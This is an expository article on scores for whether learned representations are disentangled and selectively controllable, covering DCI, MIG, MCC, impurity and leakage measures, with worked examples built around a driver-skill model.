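# Measuring whether learned representations are disentangled and selectively controllable

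## What it means for a representation to be disentangled and controllable

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers a model produces from an input such as an image, a sentence or a recording of somebody driving. Researchers call a representation disentangled when separate numbers, or separate blocks of numbers, stand for separate properties of the input, such as an object's colour and its size. A user could then look up one property without decoding everything else, and could change it without changing the others. Researchers at first judged disentanglement by eye. They have since proposed many scores for it, but they don't agree on what the scores should measure. No formal definition has won wide acceptance, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) concluded in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the popular scores measure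 different things under the name of disentanglement.

*Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) sought to describe each person's race-driving skill with one list of numbers, using recordings of 95 people, from novices to experts, on a driving simulator. Such a list is a code, and each number in it is a code dimension. The paper divides the code into blocks, or slices, one for each of six subskills that coaches recognise, including vehicle handling and gaze control. These subskills are the factors, which are properties that vary across the data and that the code should capture.

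Usually, one network, the encoder, turns an observation into a code, and another, the decoder, turns a code back into an observation. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, describes the variational autoencoder, the design behind most work on disentanglement. Training fits both networks together, rewarding accurate reconstruction of the input and penalising codes that stray from a simple reference distribution. The driver model has no encoder that takes a lap and returns the driver's skill. Instead, training adjusts each driver's code directly until the decoder's predictions match that driver's laps. For a new driver, Schrum and colleagues freeze the rest of the model and adjust only the code. The scores can be used with either design, since they require only a code and something downstream of it.

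Nobody can observe steering skill directly, so Schrum and colleagues use behavioural measures, such as steering smoothness or gaze dispersion, to stand in for subskills. They describe these measures as noisy proxies. Any error in a proxy also affects a score that compares a code with it. Measurement is easier with computer-drawn images, because whoever wrote the drawing program knows the colour of every object exactly.

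### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, distinguish three properties that people often conflate. In a modular code, each dimension carries information about at most one factor. When a code is divided into slices, modularity applies to each slice as a whole. In a compact code, only one or a few dimensions carry information about each factor. In an explicit code, a simple predictor, such as a linear one, can recover the value of each factor.

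Modularity depends on how many factors each part of a code holds, while compactness depends on how many dimensions hold each factor. Suppose a code consists of a single number, with 1 for a red circle, 2 for a red square, 3 for a blue circle and 4 for a blue square. This code is as compact as possible but not modular at all, because its only dimension carries both colour and shape. It is explicit for colour, since a cut between 2 and 3 separates red from blue, but no single cut separates circles from squares.

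A representation can be modular without being compact. Ridgeway and Mozer give the example of an object's orientation, which a code could store either as one number between 0 and 360 degrees or as a pair, its sine and cosine. The pair is less compact but arguably better, because it keeps nearly identical orientations such as 359 degrees and 1 degree close together, whereas the single number puts them at opposite ends of the scale. Ridgeway and Mozer add that forcing a network towards a minimal code can trap its training in poor solutions. They conclude that modularity and explicitness, but not compactness, define disentanglement. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, make a similar case with facial expression, which one number is unlikely to describe. A model that gives each subskill a slice of several numbers is not compact in the strict sense, but that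 does not seem to be a fault.

Explicitness can fail because noise has destroyed the information or because the information is present in a form that takes work to extract. Ridgeway and Mozer illustrate the second case with two small codes that both completely determine a yes-or-no factor. A straight line can separate the factor's two values in only one of them.

The terminology is confusing. In 2018, Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed a different set of terms, whose initials gave their framework the name DCI.

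| Property | What it requires | Name in the DCI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Each dimension or slice carries at most one factor | Disentanglement |
| Compactness | As few dimensions as possible carry each factor | Completeness |
| Explicitness | A predictor, ideally a simple one, can recover the factor values from the code | Informativeness |

So "disentanglement" may mean the whole ideal or only the condition in the first row of the table. Dittadi points out that some authors define it by the converse condition in the second row, that a change in one factor should affect only one code dimension. "Explicitness" also has two meanings. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), an extension of the original framework, uses "informativeness" for how well a sufficiently powerful predictor can do with the code, and "explicitness" only for how little power the predictor needs.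 Here, "explicitness" has the broader sense given in the table.

All of these definitions work best when the factors vary independently, but real factors often do not. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit. Type and colour are different factors, but if you know that a fruit is a banana, you can make a good guess at its colour. A part of the code that stores type will therefore also carry information about colour, which makes it less modular. Drivers plausibly pose the same problem, if practice improves steering and gaze together.

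### Reading a slice and changing it

The three properties describe what an observer can learn by looking at a code. A coach wants something more, namely to know how this driver's lap would look with better gaze control and everything else the same. That makes three questions to keep apart:

- Alignment: can an observer read the factor from its own slice, and not from the others?
- Selectivity: does changing the slice change only the behaviour that belongs to its factor?
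- Influence: does that behaviour depend mainly on its own slice, rather than on the rest of the code?

Good alignment does not guarantee selectivity, because alignment measures an association while selectivity depends on the effect of an intervention. To test alignment, a researcher collects codes and factor values from many drivers and checks whether one predicts the other. To test selectivity, the researcher overwrites a slice of the code and observes what the decoder produces.

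Suppose that practised drivers both steer well and look in the right places, so the steering and gaze slices have a correlation of 0.8 across drivers. Suppose also that the decoder computes gaze behaviour from the gaze slice alone. The steering slice then predicts 64 per cent of the variance in gaze behaviour, but overwriting the steering slice does not change gaze behaviour.

The opposite failure is also possible, and it should concern a coach more. A gaze slice may carry information only about gaze skill while the decoder uses it to compute steering as well. How well a code lines up with drivers' skills therefore doesn't determine how the decoder uses it. Interventions also create combinations that the data may never contain, such as a novice's steering with an expert's gaze, and good predictions on ordinary drivers are weak evidence about how well the model predicts those combinations.

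This gap shows up in trained models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied two language models with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Their sentences were labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features were associated with only one of these four concepts, so Mueller and colleagues expected that increasing the feature for one concept would leave the others unchanged. Instead, it often shifted several unrelated concepts at once. The study tested only four concepts in sentences from an artificial grammar, so it does not establish how common the problem is elsewhere, but it does show that a concept can be readable from a feature without being selectively controllable through it.

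Schrum and colleagues also note that training can tie a slice to a label without ensuring that changing the slice changes behaviour as expected. To address this, they train on swaps, replacing one driver's slice with another driver's for the same subskill while keeping the other slices fixed.

Selectivity and influence are easier to confuse with each other, since both involve changing slices. A toy version of the driver model separates them. Let $z_1$ be the steering slice and $z_2$ the gaze slice, each a single number with variance 1, and let the two be independent across drivers. Let $y_1$ be the behavioural measure for steering and $y_2$ the one for gaze, and let the model produce them as follows:

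$$y_1 = z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$$
$$y_2 = 0.2\,z_1 + z_2$$

Because the slices are independent, shared practice is no longer a problem, and any association between a slice and a measure comes from these two equations. Raising $z_1$ by one unit raises the steering measure by 1 and the gaze measure by 0.2. Raising $z_2$ by one unit raises the gaze measure by 1 and the steering measure by 0.5. The steering slice, $z_1$, is therefore more selective, since its off-target change is a fifth of the intended one rather than half.

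The gaze slice has half as much effect on the steering measure as the steering slice does. On the gaze measure, the interfering slice has only a fifth of the effect of the gaze slice. Steering therefore does worse than gaze on influence, although it does better on selectivity. The results differ because selectivity compares one slice's effects across all the measures, while influence compares the effects of all the slices on one measure. Mueller and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, between a feature that affects only its own concept and a concept that only its own feature affects.

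### Why the factors need labels

So far we have simply known that $z_1$ was steering and $z_2$ was gaze. A model that learns from raw recordings has no such knowledge, and it could just as well arrive at this code:

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is the old code rotated by 45 degrees. No information is lost, because subtracting $w_2$ from $w_1$ and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back $z_1$, and adding them and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back $z_2$. The new dimensions also have variance 1 and no correlation. If the original slices follow a normal distribution, the two codes have exactly the same distribution, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation will produce exactly the same driving. But neither new dimension controls steering or gaze separately. For example, raising $w_1$ by one unit raises the steering measure by about 1.06 and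 the gaze measure by about 0.85.

Eastwood and colleagues use a mixture of this kind to show that a code can be perfectly explicit without being modular at all. When every code dimension contains the same amount of information about every factor, a linear predictor can still recover all the factors perfectly, but the code gets a disentanglement score of zero, the worst possible.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018; published 2019) proved that no training method can, in general, find the right axes from unlabelled data. For any set of two or more independent factors with a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$.

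The proof builds these entangled twins explicitly:

1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile, which spreads every factor evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal distribution. The factors now form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction.
3. Rotate the cloud (strictly, multiply by an orthogonal matrix) so that each new coordinate mixes all of the old ones. The cloud does not change shape.
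4. Run the second and first steps backwards, which restores the original distribution.

The result applies more widely because the construction goes through the normal distribution. Two evenly distributed factors fill a square, and an ordinary 45-degree rotation would be detectable because it would stand the square on its corner. The four steps avoid this by leaving the square's orientation unchanged.

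Pairing the twin with a decoder that undoes the scrambling gives a model that generates exactly the same observations as the original. A method that uses only the observations must return the same code for both models, and that code cannot be disentangled with respect to both sets of factors. More data will not help, since both models would generate the same data.

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues do not claim the task is impossible in practice. Real data may have structure that a model with suitable built-in preferences can exploit. But those preferences must match the data, and unlabelled data alone cannot confirm that they do. When the same researchers trained more than 12,000 models, they found no way to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels.

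Scoring has the same problem, because most scores compare codes with known factor values. Carbonneau and colleagues review only scores of this kind because very few others exist. The labels used in training can contain little information. Ridgeway and Mozer, for example, train with a helper who sorts examples by their similarity on one factor without naming it. Schrum and colleagues use drills and tests, such as peak sideways force on a skidpad for vehicle handling and a written test for know-how. In the toy model, the labels are the imperfect measures $y_1$ and $y_2$. Since $y_1$ contains some of $z_2$, even a perfect steering slice would only partly match its label.

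## Alignment scores: from a table of associations to one number

Most alignment scores are computed from a set of codes and factor values in two steps. The first step builds an association matrix, a table with a row for each code dimension or slice and a column for each factor, where each entry measures how strongly the two are associated. The second step reduces the table to one number.

Published scores usually come with a fixed choice for each step. Locatello and colleagues separated the steps and ran every kind of reduction on every kind of matrix. This separation is useful because two scores can disagree for unrelated reasons. They may measure different patterns in the table, which means they define disentanglement differently. Or they may be computed from different tables, which may differ only because of how the associations were estimated.

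### Filling in the matrix

Researchers commonly estimate the associations in one of four ways.

**Predictor importance.** This method trains a predictor to recover a factor from the whole code, then measures how much the predictor relies on each dimension. Eastwood and Williams used two kinds of predictor for their DCI framework. The first is lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the total size of its weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. A dimension's importance is the absolute size of its weight. The second is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits such as "is dimension 3 above 0.7?" Here, a dimension's importance is how much the splits on it improve the prediction. Locatello and colleagues used boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

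**Single-dimension accuracy** measures how well each dimension predicts the factor on its own. For a continuous factor, the usual measure is R², the share of the factor's variance that a linear regression explains. For a categorical factor, it is the accuracy of a simple classifier.

**Mutual information.** This is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. When a code dimension completely determines a factor, it equals the factor's entropy $H(v)$, which is the uncertainty there was to begin with. To estimate it, researchers usually sort both quantities into bins and count:

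$$I(v;c) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of examples whose factor value falls in bin $a$, $P(b)$ is the share whose code value falls in bin $b$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share in both.

**Correlation.** Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values, so it also has an absolute value of 1 for a curve that always rises or always falls.

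Mutual information makes the fewest assumptions about the shape of the relationship, so it would detect a U-shaped one that a linear regression misses, but it needs a lot of data. Locatello and colleagues used 10,000 examples and 20 bins for each quantity, which makes 400 cells. The 95 drivers in the racing study would leave at least three quarters of those cells empty, and chance clusters of drivers would look like mutual information. According to Carbonneau and colleagues, the estimate also depends on how fine the bins are and is especially unreliable when one of the two quantities has several dimensions.

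For the toy driver model, R² is easy to work out by hand. The steering measure, $y_1 = z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$, has variance $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. The steering slice contributes 1 of that and the gaze slice 0.25, so their R² values are 0.8 and 0.2. The same calculation for the gaze measure completes the matrix:

| | Steering measure | Gaze measure |
|---|---|---|
| Steering slice | 0.80 | 0.038 |
| Gaze slice | 0.20 | 0.96 |

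Predictor importance uses the whole code at once, so it can divide credit among dimensions, whereas the other three methods credit each dimension on its own. In the earlier case, the steering slice predicts gaze behaviour only because the two slices are correlated. This produces a large off-target entry in the R² matrix, but a lasso fitted on both slices would give the steering slice a weight of zero.

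Lasso's tendency to set weights to zero can also make a code look more compact than it is. Carbonneau and colleagues stored each factor in two identical dimensions, and then in four. Lasso can predict a factor from one copy and give the others zero weight, and the lasso-based compactness score was a perfect 1.0 in both cases.

### DCI: how widely the importance spreads

Suppose a representation has $L$ code dimensions and the data has $K$ factors. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of dimension $i$ for predicting factor $j$, scaled so that each column sums to 1. The DCI framework produces three scores.

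For disentanglement, which is modularity in the terms used here, divide each row by its sum to get shares $P_{ij}$. These show how dimension $i$ splits its importance among the factors. Then measure how uneven the split is:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad D = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\rho_i D_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_{ij}$$

The sum in $D_i$ is minus the entropy of the shares. The score is therefore 1 for a dimension that matters for only one factor (entropy 0) and 0 for a dimension that matters equally for all the factors (entropy 1). The weights $\rho_i$ ensure that dimensions that hardly matter for any factor have little effect on the average.

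Completeness, or compactness, uses the same calculation on columns, which already add up to 1:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} C_j$$

Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictor itself. Eastwood and colleagues compute it as 1 minus the average prediction loss, so higher is better. It belongs with the other two scores because importances from a predictor that can't predict anything are useless.

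Here is a small matrix to work through. It describes three code dimensions and three properties of a drawn object:

| | Colour | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dimension 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Dimension 1 is the main carrier of both colour and size, so this code is not very modular. The importance of dimension 1 is split evenly between two of the three factors, which gives an entropy of $\log_3 2 = 0.63$ and a score of $D_1 = 0.37$. Dimensions 2 and 3 each have shares of 2/7 and 5/7, which gives an entropy of 0.54 and a score of 0.46. Dimension 1 has 1.6 of the total importance of 3, so its weight is 0.53, and the other two have weights of 0.23 each. The weighted average is $D = 0.41$.

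The colour column (0.8, 0.2, 0) has entropy 0.46, so it scores 0.54. Size has the same numbers in a different order and also scores 0.54. Shape, split evenly between two dimensions, scores 0.37. The average is $C = 0.49$.

These scores depend on how many rows and columns the table has, because those numbers set the base of the logarithm. A factor split evenly between two dimensions has a completeness of 0 when the code has two dimensions, 0.37 when it has three and 0.70 when it has ten. Padding a code with useless dimensions therefore improves its completeness. A dimension that mixes two factors also gets a higher disentanglement score when the researcher has labelled more factors. Comparing DCI scores makes little sense across studies that differ in the number of dimensions or factors.

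The choice of predictor can matter even more. Eastwood and colleagues treated the raw pixels of robot arm photographs, labelled with seven factors, as a code and scored them. Disentanglement was 0.22 with a neural network as the predictor and 0.84 with a random forest, which is implausibly high for raw pixels.

Eastwood and colleagues show that if disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1, and there are as many dimensions as factors, then each dimension is one factor, up to a reversible change of scale. The proof requires that an importance be zero only if the predictor does not use that dimension at all. Random-forest importances satisfy this condition, but importances that average over examples can break it, because a dimension that helps on some examples and hurts on others can average out to zero.

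### Gap scores: the best carrier against the runner-up

The mutual information gap (MIG) uses much less of the matrix. For each factor, find the code dimension with the most mutual information, subtract the figure for the runner-up, and divide by the factor's entropy:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{I(c_{(1)};v_j) - I(c_{(2)};v_j)}{H(v_j)}$$

where $c_{(1)}$ and $c_{(2)}$ are the best and second-best dimensions for factor $j$. The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) takes the same gap in single-dimension accuracy instead of mutual information.

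Suppose the entries in the example matrix are mutual information as a fraction of each factor's entropy. The gap is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ for colour, 0.6 for size and 0 for shape, so MIG is 0.4.

The gaps for colour and size are the same as they would be if different dimensions carried them. MIG computes the gap within each column, so it doesn't depend on whether two columns peak in the same row. As Locatello and colleagues point out, MIG and SAP therefore measure compactness, though papers often report them as measures of disentanglement in general. An extreme case is the earlier code that used one number for a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, with a second dimension added that is always zero. Its MIG is a perfect 1, because one dimension determines both colour and shape and the other carries no information, but its DCI disentanglement is 0.

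Gap scores are also crude measures of compactness because they use only the top two entries. Suppose several dimensions of an eight-dimensional code carry a factor equally. The gap is 0 whether two dimensions carry it or four, but completeness falls from $1 - \log_8 2 = 0.67$ to $1 - \log_8 4 = 0.33$. In Carbonneau and colleagues' test with duplicated factors, MIG and SAP were 0.0 for both two and four copies, while random-forest completeness fell from 0.7 to 0.4.

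This matters for any model that represents a factor with more than one number. Carbonneau and colleagues also tested angles stored as a sine and a cosine, a sensible design, and MIG was again 0.0, although random-forest disentanglement was a perfect 1.0. A researcher with multi-number slices should let each row of the matrix stand for a slice. Predictive accuracy works well here because a regression can take a whole slice as input, whereas binned mutual information has the problem with blocks of dimensions described above.

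Two other scores apply the gap idea to rows and so measure modularity. MIG-sup takes the difference between a dimension's best and second-best factor, using mutual information divided by each factor's entropy, and averages over dimensions. The Modularity score, which comes from Ridgeway and Mozer, compares a dimension's best factor $v_*$ with all the others:

$$M_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j \neq *} I(c_i;v_j)^2}{(K-1)\,I(c_i;v_*)^2}$$

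and averages $M_i$ over the dimensions. If the three factors in the example have equal entropy, the same matrix gives these results:

| Score | Direction | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | Rows | Modularity | 0.41 |
| MIG-sup | Rows | Modularity | 0.20 |
| Modularity score | Rows | Modularity | 0.78 |
| DCI completeness | Columns | Compactness | 0.49 |
| MIG | Columns | Compactness | 0.40 |

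The first three scores measure the same property of the same table, but one is nearly four times another. The Modularity score is so high because it averages the penalty for extra associations over all the other factors. A dimension that carries two out of ten factors equally well gets 0.89 on the Modularity score, 0.70 on DCI disentanglement and 0 on MIG-sup. All three values are correct, so a reported "modularity of 0.8" can't be interpreted without knowing which formula produced it.

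Unused dimensions are also a problem for MIG-sup. It averages only over meaningful dimensions, but according to Carbonneau and colleagues it has no stated rule for selecting them, and the score can change greatly with the cut-off. DCI avoids this problem by weighting each dimension by its importance. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI reduction for this kind of work, preferably applied to two matrices, one from boosted trees and one from mutual information.

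### MCC and linear R²

Other scores come from research on identifiability, the study of when a learning method provably recovers the true factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 identifiability papers published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine used R² and only two used DCI.

To compute MCC, fill the matrix with absolute correlations, pair each factor with a different code dimension so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and take the average over the pairs:

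$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left|\text{corr}(c_{\pi(j)},v_j)\right|$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. The matching is necessary because a model that learns without labels may put colour in any dimension. It also prevents colour and size from both being matched to the same dimension, which can happen in MIG. But the entries outside the chosen pairs have no direct effect on the result, so MCC doesn't directly measure off-target information.

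Linear R² does not use the matrix. A linear regression predicts each factor from the whole code, and the score is the average share of variance explained across factors. This measures explicitness for a linear predictor. The score is suitable when a theorem guarantees recovery of the factors only up to a linear mixture, but it can't show that a code separates them.

We can compare the driver model's original slices with the rotated code from the previous section, $w_1$ and $w_2$, using the two behavioural measures as the factors. For the DCI row, we use the R² values as importances, which works here because each column adds up to 1.

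| Score | Original slices | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Linear R² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MCC | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| SAP | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Linear R² is the same for both because the rotation loses no information. MCC and SAP fall only modestly, even though neither rotated dimension is specific to one skill. The MCC of 0.75 is fairly high because $w_1$ has a correlation of 0.95 with the steering measure, but the calculation leaves out the correlation of 0.83 between $w_1$ and the gaze measure. Later tests show that correlated factors can raise the MCC of a mixed code further.

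DCI disentanglement separates the two codes most clearly, but the original slices score only 0.50, partly because the label for each skill also reflects some of the other.

### How powerful a predictor, and how large a code

Factors are easy to recover from a linear mixture and much harder to recover from raw pixels. Informativeness alone may not distinguish these codes, because a powerful enough predictor does well with both. DCI-ES, the extension by Eastwood and colleagues, therefore adds a score for explicitness in the narrow sense, meaning how little capacity a predictor needs to recover the factors from the code.

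The procedure trains a series of predictors of increasing capacity, such as trees of greater depth or neural networks with more parameters, and plots each one's loss against its capacity. If the curve starts low and stays flat, the information was easy to get at. Let $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ be the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell^b$ the loss from simply guessing, and $\ell^*$ the best loss possible. Let $A$ be the area between the curve and the lowest loss that this code achieves, counted up to the capacity where it achieves it. Then:

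$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell^b-\ell^*)}$$

Suppose the losses at capacities 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, guessing gives a loss of 1, and the best possible loss is 0. The area is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3$ and the denominator is 1, so $E = 0.7$. If the loss fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, $E$ would be 0.

A high explicitness score $E$ does not show that the code contains anything useful. If extra capacity brings no improvement, as happens with a code of pure noise, the area is zero and $E$ is 1. $E$ is therefore only meaningful alongside informativeness.

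$E$ also depends on the type of predictor. Eastwood and colleagues mixed the true factors of the robot-arm photographs linearly and got $E = 1.0$ with neural networks but 0.72 with random forests. A tree splits on one dimension at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a slanted boundary that a linear predictor represents directly. The scale for capacity also matters, because plotting parameters on a logarithmic axis changes the area. Eastwood and colleagues found that the ranking of codes stayed essentially the same on either scale, except for raw pixels with neural networks.

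The new score, explicitness, measures something that disentanglement misses. On the robot-arm data with neural-network predictors, a standard variational autoencoder had a disentanglement of 0.15, and the β-VAE, a variant trained with a heavier penalty, had 0.46. Their explicitness was nearly the same, at 0.71 and 0.74. The heavier penalty made the factors more separate but not much easier to extract.

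The final component of DCI-ES is size, $S = K/L$, the number of factors divided by the number of code dimensions. Larger codes tend to do better on the other measures, so a comparison that leaves out size can be unfair. On data with seven factors, a 10-dimensional autoencoder had an informativeness of 0.99 and an explicitness of 0.72. A 500-dimensional one reached 1.0 and 0.93, but its size score was 0.01.

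### Impurity and leakage in models with named concepts

In some models, the designer decides in advance what each part of the code should mean. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from an image, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. The driver model is similar in that every slice has an assigned subskill.

Real concepts are often correlated, and most of the scores above would penalise the code for that. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing the code with what the true labels would achieve in its place. If type predicts colour among real fruit, the part of the code for type can predict colour equally well without penalty.

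Their Oracle Impurity Score starts with a matrix $\pi(\hat c, c)$ that records how well each learned concept $\hat c_i$ predicts each true concept $c_j$. The entries are areas under the ROC curve, which run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. A second matrix, $\pi(c,c)$, records how well the true concepts predict one another. With $k$ concepts, the score is:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat c,c) - \pi(c,c)\big\rVert_F$$

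where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Zero means that the learned concepts predict exactly as much as the true ones do. Suppose there are two independent concepts and the only flaw is that the first learned concept predicts the second true one at 0.7 instead of 0.5. The score is then 0.2. Missing information raises the score as well as excess information, so a high value does not by itself show which problem the model has.

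Information about a concept can also be spread thinly over many parts of the code. The Niche Impurity Score measures this by removing every part whose correlation with a concept exceeds a threshold, predicting the concept from the remaining parts, and averaging the prediction performance over concepts and thresholds. A value near 0.5 means that the remaining parts could not predict the concepts. The score subtracts no baseline, so true correlations among the concepts can raise it.

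Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show that MIG can miss information about other concepts hidden in a code's decimals. In one hand-built code, any value from 0.95 to 1 meant that a concept was present, but the exact value also revealed the state of the four other concepts. Adding this hidden information left MIG at 99.93 per cent but raised the Oracle Impurity Score from 4.7 to 22.6 per cent.

Trained models have the same problem, and it affects control. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two bottleneck models that were about equally accurate on concepts and labels. The first kept its concept values between 0 and 1, and the second let them take any value. Correcting randomly chosen concepts by hand, which should help, raised label accuracy in the first model but sharply lowered it in the second, whose impurity scores were considerably higher. Here an alignment score did predict trouble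 with interventions, though two models are a small sample.

More recent work usually refers to this excess information as leakage and separates it by destination. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives formulas for two kinds. Concept-task leakage is what a predicted concept reveals about the final label $t$ beyond what the true concept reveals. Inter-concept leakage is what two predicted concepts reveal about each other beyond what the true ones do:

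$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(t)}\big[I(\hat c_i;t)-I(c_i;t)\big]_+, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H(\hat c_j)\,H(\hat c_i)}}\big[I(\hat c_i;\hat c_j)-I(c_i;c_j)\big]_+$$

The plus sign after the brackets means that a negative difference counts as zero. Both scores use the true concepts as a baseline, as the Oracle Impurity Score does. But subtracting the baseline can hide leakage in an inaccurately predicted concept. If a prediction loses some of the concept's own information about the label and gains an equal amount from elsewhere, the difference is zero.

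Accurate concepts can leak too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a classifier whose concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps predict the label "male". The paper's leakage score compares two linear classifiers that predict the label from the first few concepts, one using the model's concept values and the other the true ones. It repeats the comparison as it adds concepts, and averages over the cases where the model's values do better.

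A model can have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four designs, with one training run for each. Concept-task leakage was 0.052 for the basic bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept with a vector, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. It was only 0.002 for the fourth design, ECBM, which predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so there was little reason for information to leak into them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts any such route around the concepts as a separate form of leakage, which a score computed only from the concept values won't detect.

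The estimation problems from the first step also arise here. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in synthetic experiments that the stability of their information-based measure depended on the underlying classifier, and that boosted trees were the most reliable. The Niche Impurity Score performed worse. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that, across pairs of models, the score tended to fall as leakage rose, when it should have risen too.

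The two impurity scores also can't detect when a model predicts a concept correctly but from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that both scores indicated no problem in models that did this to very different degrees, because the scores compare concept values with labels and don't measure where the values came from. The researchers had to alter the images and see whether the concepts changed to find the fault.

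### The Alignment Ratio

Schrum and colleagues needed a score for slices that already have names, and they report an Alignment Ratio. They describe it in words only, as how well each subskill slice predicts its intended measures compared with the others, and they cite the DCI framework as its source. The following formula is a reconstruction from that description. Let $A_{kj}$ be the association between slice $k$ and the behavioural measure for subskill $j$, with $K$ subskills:

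$$\text{AR}_k = \frac{A_{kk}}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}A_{kj}}, \qquad \text{AR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{AR}_k$$

A value of 1 means that a slice predicts the other measures as well as its own, on average. With R² as the association, the driver model gives:

$$\text{AR}_1 = \frac{0.8}{0.038} = 20.8, \qquad \text{AR}_2 = \frac{0.96}{0.2} = 4.8, \qquad \text{AR} = 12.8$$

(The first ratio uses the unrounded value, 0.0385.) For the rotated code, with $w_1$ representing steering and $w_2$ representing gaze, the ratios are 1.3 and 3.1 and their mean is 2.2, so the score clearly separates the two codes.

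Unlike DCI disentanglement, the Alignment Ratio depends on how the slices are labelled. If training had put gaze skill in the steering slice and steering skill in the gaze slice, disentanglement would not change, because each slice would still carry mainly one factor, but the Alignment Ratio would fall to about 0.13. The lower score is right for a coach who wants to adjust steering skill, because the slice labelled "steering" would mainly carry gaze skill.

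The missing formula matters, though, because reasonable alternatives give very different numbers, and two papers could report ratios of 3 and 12 for identical models. Using the absolute correlation instead of R² gives the same driver model a ratio of 3.4. Keeping R² but dividing the average of all the on-target entries by the average of all the off-target ones gives 7.4.

The ratio also has no upper bound. If the steering slice's effect on the gaze measure fell from 0.2 to 0.02, that slice's ratio would rise from 20.8 to about 2,000. The mean would then be about 1,000, although the gaze slice would be hardly any better than before. In practice, chance correlations limit the ratio. Among 95 drivers, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities have an average R² of about 0.01, so a very large ratio mostly reflects how small the accidental correlations were. And because the ratio depends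 only on relative size, a slice that explains 2 per cent of the variance in its own measure and 0.1 per cent in the others gets a ratio of 20.

Finally, the ratio lacks the kind of baseline that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use. Suppose that steering and gaze measures have a correlation of 0.8 across drivers, and that each slice reproduces its own measure exactly. Each slice then has an R² of 1 with its own measure and 0.64 with the other, so the Alignment Ratio is 1.6. That would look like a poor result even though the slices are perfect. Ratios are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same people with the same measures, and it would help to also report the ratio calculated with the measures themselves in place of the slices.

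## Scores that hold factors of the data fixed and watch the code

The scores described so far measure associations in the data as given. For another family of scores, a researcher chooses inputs that share one factor, such as images of objects of the same size, and checks which code dimensions stay constant. Carbonneau and colleagues call these scores "intervention-based", which is easy to misread because the researcher intervenes on the factors of the data and only observes the code. These scores don't test selectivity, which would require changing the code and checking what the decoder does with it. A gaze slice that the decoder also uses to compute steering could therefore get a perfect result on every score in this section.

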